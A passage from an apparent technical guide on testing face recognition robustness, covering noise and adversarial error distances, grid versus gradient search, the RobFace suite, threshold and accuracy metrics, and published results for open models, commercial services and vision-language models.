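Researchers in the two fields also measure different things. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write E for the set of images on which a system is wrong and define

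corruption robustness = P(x ∉ E) for a randomly corrupted image x

adversarial robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε) for a clean image x

where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error. The first is an average over corrupted images, and the second is a worst case that depends only on how close the nearest failure is.

### How a gradient search works

With access to the model, a program can calculate the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the similarity score. A gradient search for dodging moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. According to Zhang and Sun, the search usually takes between 20 and 200 steps.

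This works because thousands of tiny effects add up. Suppose a pair scores 0.71, and raising or lowering any of the 37,632 values by 0.01 (about 2.5 shades) changes the score by 0.00001. If every change pushes the score down, it falls by 0.376 to about 0.33, below a threshold of 0.40. If the directions are random, most effects cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.002. The deliberate change is no larger than the random one, but it has about 194 times the effect. Real networks don't respond this evenly, but the same principle applies to small changes.

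Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so there aren't thousands of effects to combine. The gradient shows whether a slightly larger angle would lower the score, but not what the score would be at an angle ten degrees away.

### What errors in noise reveal about nearby failures

Ordinary noise tests and adversarial examples are closely related. Ford and colleagues showed how to use the error rate under random noise to estimate the distance to the nearest failure.

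Picture the boundary between correct and wrong answers as a flat wall at distance d from the photograph. Gaussian noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only movement towards the wall matters. That movement has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The system makes an error when the movement exceeds d, so the error rate is

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

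where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the error boundary is about 0.23 from the original image, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of values. For a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, that is 0.1 × √37,632, or about 19.4. The nearest failure is therefore about 83 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy. Changing 3,500 of the 37,632 values by one shade each also moves the image by about 0.23, and a viewer would be very unlikely to notice.

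The gap widens as images get larger. For CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles, the typical noise length is 5.54, so the failure is only 24 times closer than the noise.

The formula matches the one for randomized smoothing, with q = 1 − μ. If the boundary is flat, the distance guaranteed for the smoothed system equals the distance to the ordinary system's nearest failure.

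Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as one would expect from the models' errors in noise, and can be explained without a strange decision boundary.

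One of their examples also shows how the estimate can go wrong. With noise of σ = 0.08, a classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such mistake is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A tester who uses the formula should therefore count every kind of error.

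### Where the flat boundary fails

A curved boundary can give the same error rate with a very different distance to the nearest failure. Suppose a system fails exactly when an image is more than 19.56 from the original, in any direction. The length of the noise barely varies, so this system also fails on about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, but its nearest failure is 19.56 away instead of 0.23.

A typical noisy copy is still only about 0.16 from a failure in this case. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for a boundary of any shape and an error rate of μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. They need to assume a flat boundary only for the clean photograph.

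They found a real exception in a classifier of handwritten digits. Its developers had used adversarial training, in which a search alters training images to cause errors and the network then learns the correct answers for the altered images. This training made the classifier more resistant to small changes but no better at handling noise.

For a face system, the formula gives a rough estimate, because none of the classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested compared faces. Detector errors are another reason for caution, since they can create isolated failures like the one at a brightness factor of 0.30 in the first worked example. Error rates for blur and rotation can't go into the formula, because these transformations don't change pixels independently.

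The file format can also affect the score. One of their classifiers scored 57% on heavily noisy images created in memory, but only 10% on the published JPEG versions, although people could hardly see the difference. Testers should save noisy images without lossy compression, unless the real system would compress them at that point.

### Searching over rotations and shifts

Gradient search is much less effective when there are only a few numbers to adjust. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They compared random choices, a 200-step gradient search, and a grid of 775 combinations (31 angles × 25 shifts). The table gives the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

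| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps raised the models' error about as much as one random change in angle and shift. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted error against angle and shift, they found many small peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST, large flat areas gave the search no direction to follow.

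The random results also show that failures are concentrated in certain images. Ten random draws left 20% of CIFAR-10 images without a failure, whereas fewer than 1% would remain if every image failed at 39% of settings. Ten draws are enough to find failures in the most fragile images, but images that fail at only a few settings need a more thorough search.

Later work supports using grid search. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found the most failures with a grid search, and enlarging the grid from 775 to 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests pose estimation software with camera rotations that imitate aircraft turbulence. A strong gradient attack did no better than random search. GeoRobust,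 which searches the whole range and needs no access to the model, found the most failures at every rotation limit from 2 to 30 degrees. These results agree with VeriVis's advantage over gradient search.

A grid can still miss failures, because the 31 angles are 2 degrees apart and an image can fail between two of them. The accuracy figures also don't carry over to face recognition, where a working alignment step undoes most of a tilt or shift before the network sees the face. The lesson about method does carry over. For one to three parameters, a tester should use a grid or random draws, and list every distinct image where that is feasible.

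### Searching a face simulator

Some natural changes take dozens of parameters to describe, too many for a grid search. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) searched the settings of a program that renders three-dimensional heads. The program renders a front view and a side view of the same invented person, and the network has to match them. The search draws random settings around its current best guess, then moves the guess towards settings that gave low similarity scores. It needs these scores but not the network's gradient.

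In the first experiment, 30 settings controlled the shape and skin texture of the face. The network matched 99% of 100 random faces, but 64 of 100 searches, each running for up to 200 iterations, found a failure. The 36% "accuracy" under the search is the share of searches that found no failure, not the share of plausible faces the network can match.

The second experiment had 62 settings, including how far the head turns and tilts. On one network, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations (0.41%), compared with one failure in 1,000 uniform random draws (0.1%). Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the search was far more efficient, but the evidence for this is weak because the random draws produced only one failure. If random draws also failed 0.41% of the time, 1,000 draws would produce at most one failure about 9% of the time.

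Another of their baselines, which drew settings from a wide normal distribution, weakens the claim further. The network's accuracy over 1,000 draws was 99.3%, which implies seven failures, and that 0.7% failure rate is higher than the search achieved. The wide distribution produces many extreme faces, and some settings would fall outside the permitted range unless the researchers capped them. Much of the search's success may therefore come from reaching extreme faces, which a tester could do more simply.

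The faces that failed often had long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or dark skin, or left-right asymmetry, which gives a developer clues about what goes wrong. A second program starts from one failure and tests neighbouring settings until it has mapped the whole failing region. The region is more useful than a single point because a real face will never match one exact combination of 62 numbers.

Ruiz and colleagues checked the simulator against a known weakness by training two networks without photographs of faces turned far to one side, a different side for each. In the simulator, the first network scored 0.18 below a normal one on faces turned fully to its missing side, while the second scored only 0.01 below. So the simulator can reveal a real weakness in head pose. They did not do a similar check for noses, jaws or skin, and they acknowledge that the difference between simulated and real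 faces is a major limitation.

### Attack benchmarks for face recognition

Yang and colleagues built a library for testing face recognition under small pixel changes. They tested 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences, and services from Microsoft and Tencent. They report the share of attacks that succeed, the median size of the smallest successful change, and how the success rate rises with the size of the change.

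Accurate models such as ArcFace and CosFace were not substantially more robust than others. The network's architecture mattered more than the formula that guided its training, and larger networks usually resisted attacks better. Yang and colleagues judged the performance of both commercial services unacceptable.

Their success rates depend on thresholds chosen to give the best accuracy on a standard set of face pairs. For ArcFace, the threshold is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.284. A higher threshold would make impersonation harder but dodging easier. They also altered photographs after alignment, so the results for the open models don't include detection errors.

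*FACESEC* (2021) describes a similar framework and applies it to five systems. The framework covers both verification and identification, and includes attacks that someone could carry out physically as well as edits to the image file.

### A fixed suite in place of a search

Searching for the worst case again for every version of a system takes a lot of computing time. Zhang and Sun instead built RobFace, a fixed set of altered photographs that testers can use like an ordinary accuracy test, with only black-box access. It relies on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one model to often fool others. The set covers glasses, face masks, lighting, age, head pose, radial distortion (the bending caused by a lens) and two kinds of limited pixel change.

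They built the suite in three steps:

1. They took 6,000 face pairs and ran a gradient search against one model, saving an altered image whenever it did more damage than the previous ones. For glasses, this gave about 600,000 candidates, ranging from harmless to very damaging.
2. They picked five of the study's nine face recognition systems at random as a tuning group, and measured their robustness with a full gradient search called PGD.
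3. A genetic algorithm chose the candidates whose results best matched the PGD results across the tuning group. It kept between 1,251 and 3,360 images for each type of change, and 26,336 in total.

Across all nine systems, the correlation between RobFace and PGD ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, lighting, age and pose. The average was 0.95 for the systems outside the tuning group, but there were only four of these, too few for a precise estimate. When Zhang and Sun replaced the gradient search in step 1 with random sampling, the overall correlation for glasses fell to 0.19.

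A high correlation doesn't mean the scores agree. For lighting, RobFace ranked the systems correctly, but its scores differed visibly from PGD's. So an owner can use the suite to compare two systems, but not to estimate how often either one fails.

The choice of PGD as the reference is a bigger concern. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient searches such as PGD miss most failures when there are only a few parameters, as with radial distortion and some lighting changes. RobFace could match PGD almost perfectly and still miss the same failures. Comparing RobFace with a grid search on those changes would show whether it does.

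Zhang and Sun describe RobFace as about 200 times faster than existing methods. Based on the sum of their average times for the nine systems, it was 143 times faster than PGD and 224 times faster than CLEVER, a method based on the Lipschitz constant. On individual systems, it was 50 to 426 times faster than PGD. These figures exclude the time needed to build the suite, which was nearly ten hours for each type of change plus the PGD runs on the tuning group. At the average PGD time of 96 minutes, a tester who builds a new suite instead of using the published one would need to use it on about 11 systems to make up that time.

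A public test suite also lets developers train on the test images. Zhang and Sun retrained one system on RobFace, and its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. As a safeguard, an evaluator can rerun the selection step with a secret random seed to get a different set of images. The retrained system scored 0.52 on such a set.

They attribute the remaining gain to a real improvement, since the retraining was a form of adversarial training. But the new images come from the same candidate pool, with the same people and source model, so the system may just have learned the pool's peculiarities. A full PGD search on fresh photographs could distinguish between these explanations. The secret seed also gives less protection if developers can recreate the pool from the public code and train on all of it, so an evaluator should keep the source photographs secret too.

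### Does passing natural tests imply resistance to attack?

A noise test can expose a system that is easy to attack, but passing one is weak evidence of safety. If a pair passes 3,000 random noise tests at σ = 0.1, its error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/N rule. Even with a flat boundary, this only shows that the nearest failure is at a distance of at least 0.31, and a change of that size is much too small to see. Establishing a distance of at least 1 by the same method would take about 4 × 10²³ tests.

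Tests with natural transformations also rarely cover impersonation. Random blur or darkening may never make two strangers match, but an attacker can combine thousands of pixel changes that all push the score towards a match. A low false match rate (FMR) on altered photographs therefore doesn't show that the system can resist deliberate impersonation.

Failing a natural test is more informative than passing one. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences made the models look robust by blocking the gradient search, but they didn't remove the failures. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts before anyone developed a stronger attack. If a vendor claims that a system resists small pixel changes, but it does no better in noise than the undefended version, the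 owner should ask for stronger evidence.

### Does adversarial training cure natural failures?

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 classifiers more accurate on images with noise and blur but less accurate on images with fog and low contrast. At the strongest contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. An average over all corruptions would hide this loss because the gains elsewhere outweigh it.

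It also helps little with rotations and shifts. The table shows how different kinds of training affected the CIFAR-10 classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial pixel changes | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| Worst of 10 rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 69.2% |

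Training on pixel changes lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points and raised it on the worst rotations and shifts by only 3. On MNIST, it reduced worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training on the rotations and shifts themselves worked far better, especially when the network learned from the worst of ten random choices. A developer who knows which natural changes to expect should therefore train on them.

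Studies of faces support the same conclusion, though in less detail. Kang and colleagues tested ten models with defences, some using adversarial training and others altering the image before recognition. They also tested three restoration methods, which use a generative network or similar model to rebuild a clean face from a damaged one. They describe the gains in robustness to natural changes as limited. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training was the strongest defence against pixel attacks on faces, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs and required a lot of computation.

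An owner considering an adversarially trained model should compare it with the ordinary version on each transformation separately, including fog and low contrast. Retraining can shift the similarity scores, so the owner should first set each version's threshold to give the same FMR on clean photographs.

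## Scoring the test, and results for open models and commercial services

A benchmark's main score depends on how the tester sets the threshold, combines results across severity levels, and counts photographs in which the system finds no face. Published face recognition results differ in all three, so their scores often aren't comparable even when they appear to be.

### Fixed and refitted thresholds

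A tester can set the threshold on clean photographs and keep it for the whole test, or choose a new one for each set of altered photographs, which nearly always gives a higher score. The table uses invented results for 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs. Balanced accuracy, 1 − (FNMR + FMR)/2, gives both kinds of pair equal weight.

| Photographs | Threshold | FNMR | FMR | Balanced accuracy |
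|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40 | 1% | 0.1% | 99.45% |
| Noisy, threshold kept | 0.40 | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| Noisy, threshold refitted | 0.28 | 4% | 2% | 97% |

A working system applies one threshold to every photograph, so its owner would get the 90% result and turn away one genuine user in five. The 97% result is useful to researchers because it indicates whether noisy embeddings still hold enough information to tell people apart. To get 97% in practice, the owner would have to lower the threshold to 0.28, and the system would then accept one stranger in 50 on noisy photographs.

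Many face benchmarks follow the protocol of LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a public set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The tester divides 6,000 pairs of photographs into ten parts, chooses the best threshold on nine of them, scores the tenth, and repeats this for each part. If every pair is corrupted, this procedure fits the threshold to corrupted photographs. *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol. Kang and colleagues tested commercial services and write that they chose the best threshold "for each dataset", which could mean one threshold for LFW or a new one for every corrupted copy of it. Choosing a new one each time would make the services look better than they are.

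Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes. A score of 99% can mean that it rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts no strangers, or the reverse. For most owners, the FNMR at a fixed FMR is more useful. The tester finds the threshold that gives the required FMR on pairs of unaltered photographs of different people, then reports both error rates on the altered photographs at that threshold.

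Measuring a very low false match rate (FMR) takes far more different-person pairs than LFW provides. If a system makes no false matches on 3,000 such pairs, the 3/N rule only puts its FMR below about 0.1%, while a border system may need an FMR of one in a million. Comparing every photograph with every other one gives more pairs. For example, 1,000 people with one photograph each give 499,500 different-person pairs, although these pairs are not independent of each other.

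### Relative corruption error and what an average hides

Kang and colleagues average a model's accuracy over the five severities of each corruption and then over all 20 corruptions. They express the loss as the relative corruption error:

RCE = (A_clean − A_corrupted) / A_clean

TopoFR scores 99.78% on clean photographs and 92.49% on corrupted ones, so its RCE is 7.29/99.78, or about 7.3%.

RCE can make a large increase in errors look small. TopoFR gets 13 of the 6,000 clean pairs wrong, but at 92.49% accuracy it would get about 450 wrong, 34 times as many. Guessing scores 50% on this task, so even a model that has stopped working has an RCE of only about 50%. RCE can also rank two models differently from their accuracy on corrupted photographs. AdaFace scores slightly higher than ArcFace on those photographs (95.20% against 95.16%), but its RCE is worse (4.6% against 4.4%) because its clean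 score was higher. Reporting both clean and corrupted accuracy lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

TopoFR averages 99.3%, 97.6%, 94.4%, 88.6% and 82.5% at severity levels 1 to 5. Its overall figure of 92.49% is therefore much too low for a camera whose images are never worse than level 2, and too high for one that often produces level 5 images.

The choice of corruptions matters as much. Five of the 20 are kinds of random noise, so noise makes up a quarter of the score. ArcFace beats TopoFR by 2.7 points on the full average, but without those five, TopoFR leads 96.1% to 95.8%. An owner with a good camera in a well-lit place might reasonably choose TopoFR, while one with a cheap camera in a dark hallway might choose ArcFace.

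### Confidence intervals when photographs share a person

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that every test case is independent. Face tests break this assumption, because a person who is hard to recognise in one photograph is often hard to recognise in others. If each of n pairs belongs to a person with m pairs, and results for the same person have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of pairs is about

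n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test has 100 people with 30 pairs each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 pairs give about as much information as 440 independent ones. For a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is then 1.0 percentage points, while the usual formula gives 0.4.

Seo and colleagues built a test set of 700 photographs of 70 older Korean celebrities, ten of each. These make 3,150 possible same-person pairs, 45 per celebrity, and the test uses 3,000 of them. Each photograph therefore appears in about nine same-person pairs, so one bad photograph can cause nine errors. Their six models score between 99.03% and 99.22% on the clean set, a difference of about 11 pairs, so it would be unwise to rank the models by these scores.

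Resampling people gives a better confidence interval. *Beyond Landmark Extraction* (Mauree and Arya, 2026), a study of hand gestures, draws participants at random with replacement, keeps all of each participant's images together, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a face test, a same-person pair counts once for each time that person is drawn. A different-person pair counts once for each combination of draws of its two people, so if one is drawn twice and the other three times, the pair counts six times.

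To compare two models, the tester should use the same resampled people for both and look at the interval for the difference. Even then, a few differences will look real by chance. Mauree and Arya found that one version of their classifier beat another by 0.22 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Nineteen models make 171 possible comparisons. Across 100 combinations of corruption and severity, there are 17,100 comparisons, and about 855 would pass a 5% test even if all the models were equally good.

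### Results for 19 open models

Kang and colleagues' main results come from LFW. In the table, models with the suffix "IR" all use the IResNet50 network design but differ in their loss function, the formula that guides training.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted, average | RCE | Corrupted, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 95.20% | 4.6% | 90.64% |
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 95.16% | 4.4% | 88.33% |
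| TransFace | 99.75% | 94.58% | 5.2% | 86.44% |
| ElasticFace | 99.80% | 94.43% | 5.4% | 85.22% |
| CosFace-IR | 99.70% | 93.93% | 5.8% | 83.77% |
| ArcFace-IR | 99.67% | 93.30% | 6.4% | 82.89% |
| AM-IR | 99.18% | 93.03% | 6.2% | 84.40% |
| FaceNet | 99.23% | 92.51% | 6.8% | 82.53% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 92.49% | 7.3% | 82.51% |
| MobileFace | 99.43% | 91.50% | 8.0% | 79.86% |
| ResNet50 | 99.72% | 91.23% | 8.5% | 79.21% |
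| Softmax-IR | 99.53% | 91.17% | 8.4% | 79.46% |
| SphereFace-IR | 99.57% | 90.66% | 8.9% | 78.55% |
| ShuffleNet-v2 | 99.15% | 89.47% | 9.8% | 78.17% |
| ShuffleNet | 99.43% | 88.84% | 10.7% | 77.42% |
| CosFace | 98.63% | 88.28% | 10.5% | 76.45% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.10% | 87.98% | 11.2% | 76.19% |
| MobileNet | 99.40% | 87.47% | 12.0% | 74.71% |
| SphereFace | 98.20% | 84.63% | 13.8% | 74.39% |

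Accuracy on clean photographs is a poor way to choose between good models. TopoFR has the third-highest clean score, but on corrupted photographs it does no better than FaceNet, a 2015 model that makes more than three times as many mistakes on clean ones. ArcFace ranks tenth on clean photographs but second on corrupted ones.

Across the 19 models, the clean and corrupted scores have a rank correlation of about 0.7, which contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that the two are uncorrelated. The same model ranks first on both scores, and another ranks last on both. Among the ten models with a clean score of at least 99.5%, however, the correlation falls to about 0.4. Those ten differ by at most 20 of the 6,000 clean pairs, so their clean ranking depends a lot on chance.

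AdaFace's score of 95.20% may be wrong. Kang and colleagues also publish results for each severity, and for the other 18 models these average to the figures in the table. AdaFace's results average 96.77%, which would give it an RCE of 3.1% and a clear lead over ArcFace, whereas at 95.20% the two are practically tied. Anyone choosing between them would do well to test both again.

Small networks did surprisingly well. MobileFace, which has 1.2 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), scored 91.50%. This was slightly more than ResNet50, which has 40.3 million parameters and was trained with the same loss function. The result is encouraging for face recognition on phones, although ResNet50 was better on clean photographs.

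Kang and colleagues attribute ArcFace's resistance to noise to its loss function. But ArcFace-IR, which uses the same loss, scored 87.05% under Gaussian noise, compared with 93.21% for ArcFace. Something else must account for much of the difference, perhaps the network's design or its training photographs. A test report should therefore name the exact model file, because "ArcFace" alone could mean either model.

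The ranking of the models also depends on the dataset. Kang and colleagues repeated the test on CFP-FP, which compares frontal faces with profiles (500 people and 7,000 pairs), and on YTF, which they tested using single frames from 5,000 pairs of YouTube videos. AdaFace was the most robust overall on CFP-FP, but ElasticFace did best at the mildest severity. On YTF, every model scored lower on clean images, and the models differed more. ArcFace was the most robust to noise, and TransFace to snow, colour shift and motion blur.

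For changes of appearance such as age and expression, Kang and colleagues report that accuracy on clean photographs does predict accuracy on the edited ones. The editing tool may explain this, because it seems to lower every model's accuracy by about three points, which leaves their order unchanged. The published averages for these edits also include the clean photographs as an eleventh entry. Without it, AdaFace's average falls from 97.47% to 97.23%.

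### Noise and defocus blur do the most harm

Averaged over the 19 models, accuracy was lowest under salt-and-pepper noise (72.6%), though the published strength of that noise is almost certainly wrong. The next lowest accuracies were under shot noise (81.3%), Gaussian noise (83.6%), impulse noise (85.0%), defocus blur (86.9%), speckle noise (87.3%) and low contrast (89.2%).

Defocus blur is the fifth most harmful of the 20 corruptions, ahead of one kind of noise. Eighteen of the 19 models lost more than ten percentage points to it, and FaceNet lost 4.9. AdaFace fell from 99.83% to 87.34%, or to 91.7% according to its results by severity. Kang and colleagues nevertheless give defocus blur as an example when they write that most models lose a negligible amount under sensor corruptions.

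The mistake probably comes from averaging. The other two sensor corruptions, colour shift and pixelation, left the models with 99.2% and 98.3%, which raises the category's average to 94.8%. The first level of colour shift has a maximum shift of zero, so a fifth of that test doesn't change the hue.

Defocus blur causes nearly all of its drop in scores at the higher levels. AdaFace scored 99.8% at a blur radius of 3 pixels, 97.4% at 6, 86.8% at 8 and 74.9% at 10. An owner whose camera is occasionally slightly out of focus need not worry about this result, but one whose fixed-focus camera captures people at different distances should measure the blur.

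### Commercial services and rejected photographs

Kang and colleagues tested three Chinese services, run by Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), iFLYTEK (a speech and AI company) and Tencent. On clean photographs, the services scored 99.65%, 97.99% and 99.75% respectively, and none rejected any input. On corrupted photographs, they often reported finding no face.

This calls for two figures besides the rejection rate. Accepted-sample accuracy is the share of correct answers among the cases that the service did decide. Actual accuracy counts every rejection as a mistake:

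actual accuracy = (1 − rejection rate) × accepted-sample accuracy

Under Gaussian noise, Tencent's service rejected 48.87% of cases and was right on 95.94% of the others. Its actual accuracy was therefore 0.5113 × 0.9594, or 49.05%.

| Corruption | Aliyun: rejected / right on the rest | iFLYTEK: rejected / right on the rest | Tencent: rejected / right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100% / none left | 98.95% / 90.48% | 86.03% / 66.59% |
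| Gaussian noise | 89.96% / 99.17% | 71.75% / 91.65% | 48.87% / 95.94% |
| Frost on the lens | 62.80% / 99.06% | 39.99% / 92.31% | 19.35% / 97.95% |
| Fog | 44.27% / 99.22% | 7.36% / 92.15% | 17.11% / 97.60% |
| Random occlusion | 39.91% / 97.86% | 29.54% / 86.87% | 40.36% / 98.77% |
| Defocus blur | 9.55% / 98.58% | 1.20% / 88.56% | 5.60% / 96.79% |
| JPEG compression | 0.54% / 99.71% | 0.03% / 96.30% | 0.13% / 99.56% |

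Over all 20 corruptions, Aliyun had a rejection rate of 35.3% and an actual accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 25.7% and 69.7% for iFLYTEK and 19.9% and 78.6% for Tencent.

The services seem to follow different policies. Aliyun's service refuses many photographs and is rarely wrong about the rest. Under defocus blur, iFLYTEK's service accepts nearly all photographs and gets more than one case in nine wrong.

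Kang and colleagues conclude that Tencent has the highest accepted-sample accuracy, but this follows from an error in Aliyun's average. Aliyun rejected every case with salt-and-pepper noise, so its accuracy there is undefined, but the published average of 94.47% counts it as zero. Over the other 19 corruptions, Aliyun averages 99.2% and Tencent averages 98.1%.

The corrected comparison is still biased towards Aliyun because the two services accept different photographs. Aliyun accepted only a tenth of the cases with Gaussian noise, and these probably came mostly from the mildest of the five levels. Tencent accepted half, including many harder ones. A fair comparison would score both services on the cases that both accept, and also report how many cases each one rejects.

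Kang and colleagues' introduction describes the 48.9% as a share of images, but the formula for actual accuracy only works if it is a share of pairs. They appear to have corrupted both photographs in every pair, and the service must find a face in both to compare them. If the two detections are independent, a service that finds 71.5% of faces can compare only 51% of pairs, so Tencent's detector may have missed faces in as few as 28% of the individual photographs. At a border gate or a front door, only the new photograph would be noisy, so the rejection rate would be closer to the rate for single images.

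### When a rejection counts as a failure

For a phone, a rejection is usually safer than a false match, because a rejected owner only has to type a passcode, while a false match would open the phone to a stranger. At a border gate, a rejected traveller goes to an officer, which keeps the border secure but lengthens the queue. If a gate handles 10,000 travellers a day and rejects 3% of them, checking each one for two minutes adds ten hours of work for officers every day.

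A watchlist search has no passcode or officer to fall back on, so a rejection is as bad as a missed match, and harder to notice. When the camera's software finds no face, it runs no search, and nobody learns that a person on the list has walked past.

The tester can account for this by including rejections in both error rates. If r is the rejection rate, then

share of genuine users who fail = r + (1 − r) × FNMR

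share of strangers who get in = (1 − r) × FMR

where the FNMR and FMR cover accepted cases only. Rejections raise the first figure and lower the second. For Tencent under Gaussian noise, accuracy alone doesn't determine either of them. Assume that the service rejects same-person and different-person pairs equally often. If all its mistakes on accepted cases were missed matches, 53% of genuine pairs would fail and no strangers would get in. If all of them were false matches, 49% of genuine pairs would fail and about 4% of strangers would get in, which would be a disaster for almost any security system. The published 49.05% is the same in both cases.

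Kang and colleagues call the services' failures catastrophic, which is fair for a watchlist camera that actually produces such noisy pictures. For unlocking a phone, however, giving no result for a very noisy photograph may be the desired behavior.

### Whether services and open models are comparable

Open models scored far higher for robustness than commercial services, mostly because of the test's design. Under Gaussian noise, for example, ArcFace scored 93.21% and Tencent 49.05%.

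The scoring is one cause. An open model in this test always gives an answer, so it scores about 50% even when it is only guessing, whereas a service that rejects everything scores zero. If a rejection counts as "no match" instead, as it would when face recognition controls a door lock, the service is right on every different-person pair it rejects. Assuming again that rejections are equally common in both kinds of pair, Tencent's score under Gaussian noise rises from 49% to 73%. The averages over all corruptions become 88.6% for Tencent, 82.6% for iFLYTEK and 81.9% for Aliyun. The open models range from 84.6% to 95.2%, so Tencent would be among the weaker ones.

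The remaining gap may come from face detection. Kang and colleagues corrupted crops that a detector called MTCNN had already aligned, so the open models always received a well-placed face, while the services had to find one in the corrupted picture. No service rejected a clean photograph, so the cropping alone isn't the problem. But these results can't show whether Tencent's recognition network handles noise worse than ArcFace does.

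A fair test would corrupt the original photographs and run each open model's own detector on them. Mauree and Arya did this for hand gestures and counted each failed detection as a wrong answer. Their detector missed the hand in 3.1% of unaltered test photographs and in up to 14.3% of corrupted ones. Those rates don't apply to faces, but the same procedure would work.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) kept the recognition model the same and changed only the steps before it, using seven face detectors and four ways of resizing the picture. On photographs with deliberate pixel changes, the choice of detector had a large effect on the results, while the resizing method had very little.

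Two published tests of TopoFR produced similar averages but very different results for some individual corruptions. Seo and colleagues report 99.80% accuracy on clean LFW images, and Kang and colleagues report 99.78%. For the ten corruptions that both tested, their averages at level 5 were 84.0% and 83.1%. But under Gaussian noise Seo and colleagues got 76.6% and Kang and colleagues 58.5%, while under facial distortion (a rubbery warping of the picture) they got 73.1% and 83.4%. Seo and colleagues used a larger version of the network and a different detector, RetinaFace, and either could be responsible for the differences. Matching an earlier study's average is therefore weak evidence that a tester has reproduced its results.

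Cleaning up a photograph before recognition can raise or lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues found that GFPGAN, a network that restores damaged face images, raised accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise by about 21 points on average but lowered AdaFace's overall average by two points.

### Vision-language models

Kang and colleagues also gave corrupted face pairs to four vision-language models, which are general chatbots that accept images. They asked each model to answer 1 if the faces belonged to the same person and 0 if not. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was right 98.98% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus was right 87.76% of the time. Two open models, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5, scored 52.04% and 50.00% because they answered 0 to nearly every pair.

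GPT-4o mini's score of 98.98% is higher than any face recognition model's average on corrupted LFW, and Kang and colleagues present it as a promising direction. But the evidence is weak. Their appendix gives the prompt and the scores but no sample size. All four percentages fit a test of 98 pairs, with 97, 86, 51 and 49 correct answers. No smaller number of pairs can produce 98.98%, though a multiple such as 196 would also fit. If there were 98 pairs, each of the 20 corruptions had fewer than five on average, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini runs from about 94% to almost 100%, which includes the averages of AdaFace and ArcFace.

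The comparison has other weaknesses. The specialised models' averages come from 6,000 pairs at each of 100 settings, and the chatbots' pairs may have been easier. LFW consists of public photographs of well-known people, which a chatbot may have seen in training with names attached. Because the chatbots answer only 0 or 1, a bank that needs an FMR of one in a million can't raise the threshold, as it could with an ordinary face recognition system. GPT-4o mini also dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how well the chatbots available in 2026 perform. A useful repeat would test current chatbots and a few specialised models on the same several thousand pairs of private photographs.

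### Harder photographs and adapting to corruption

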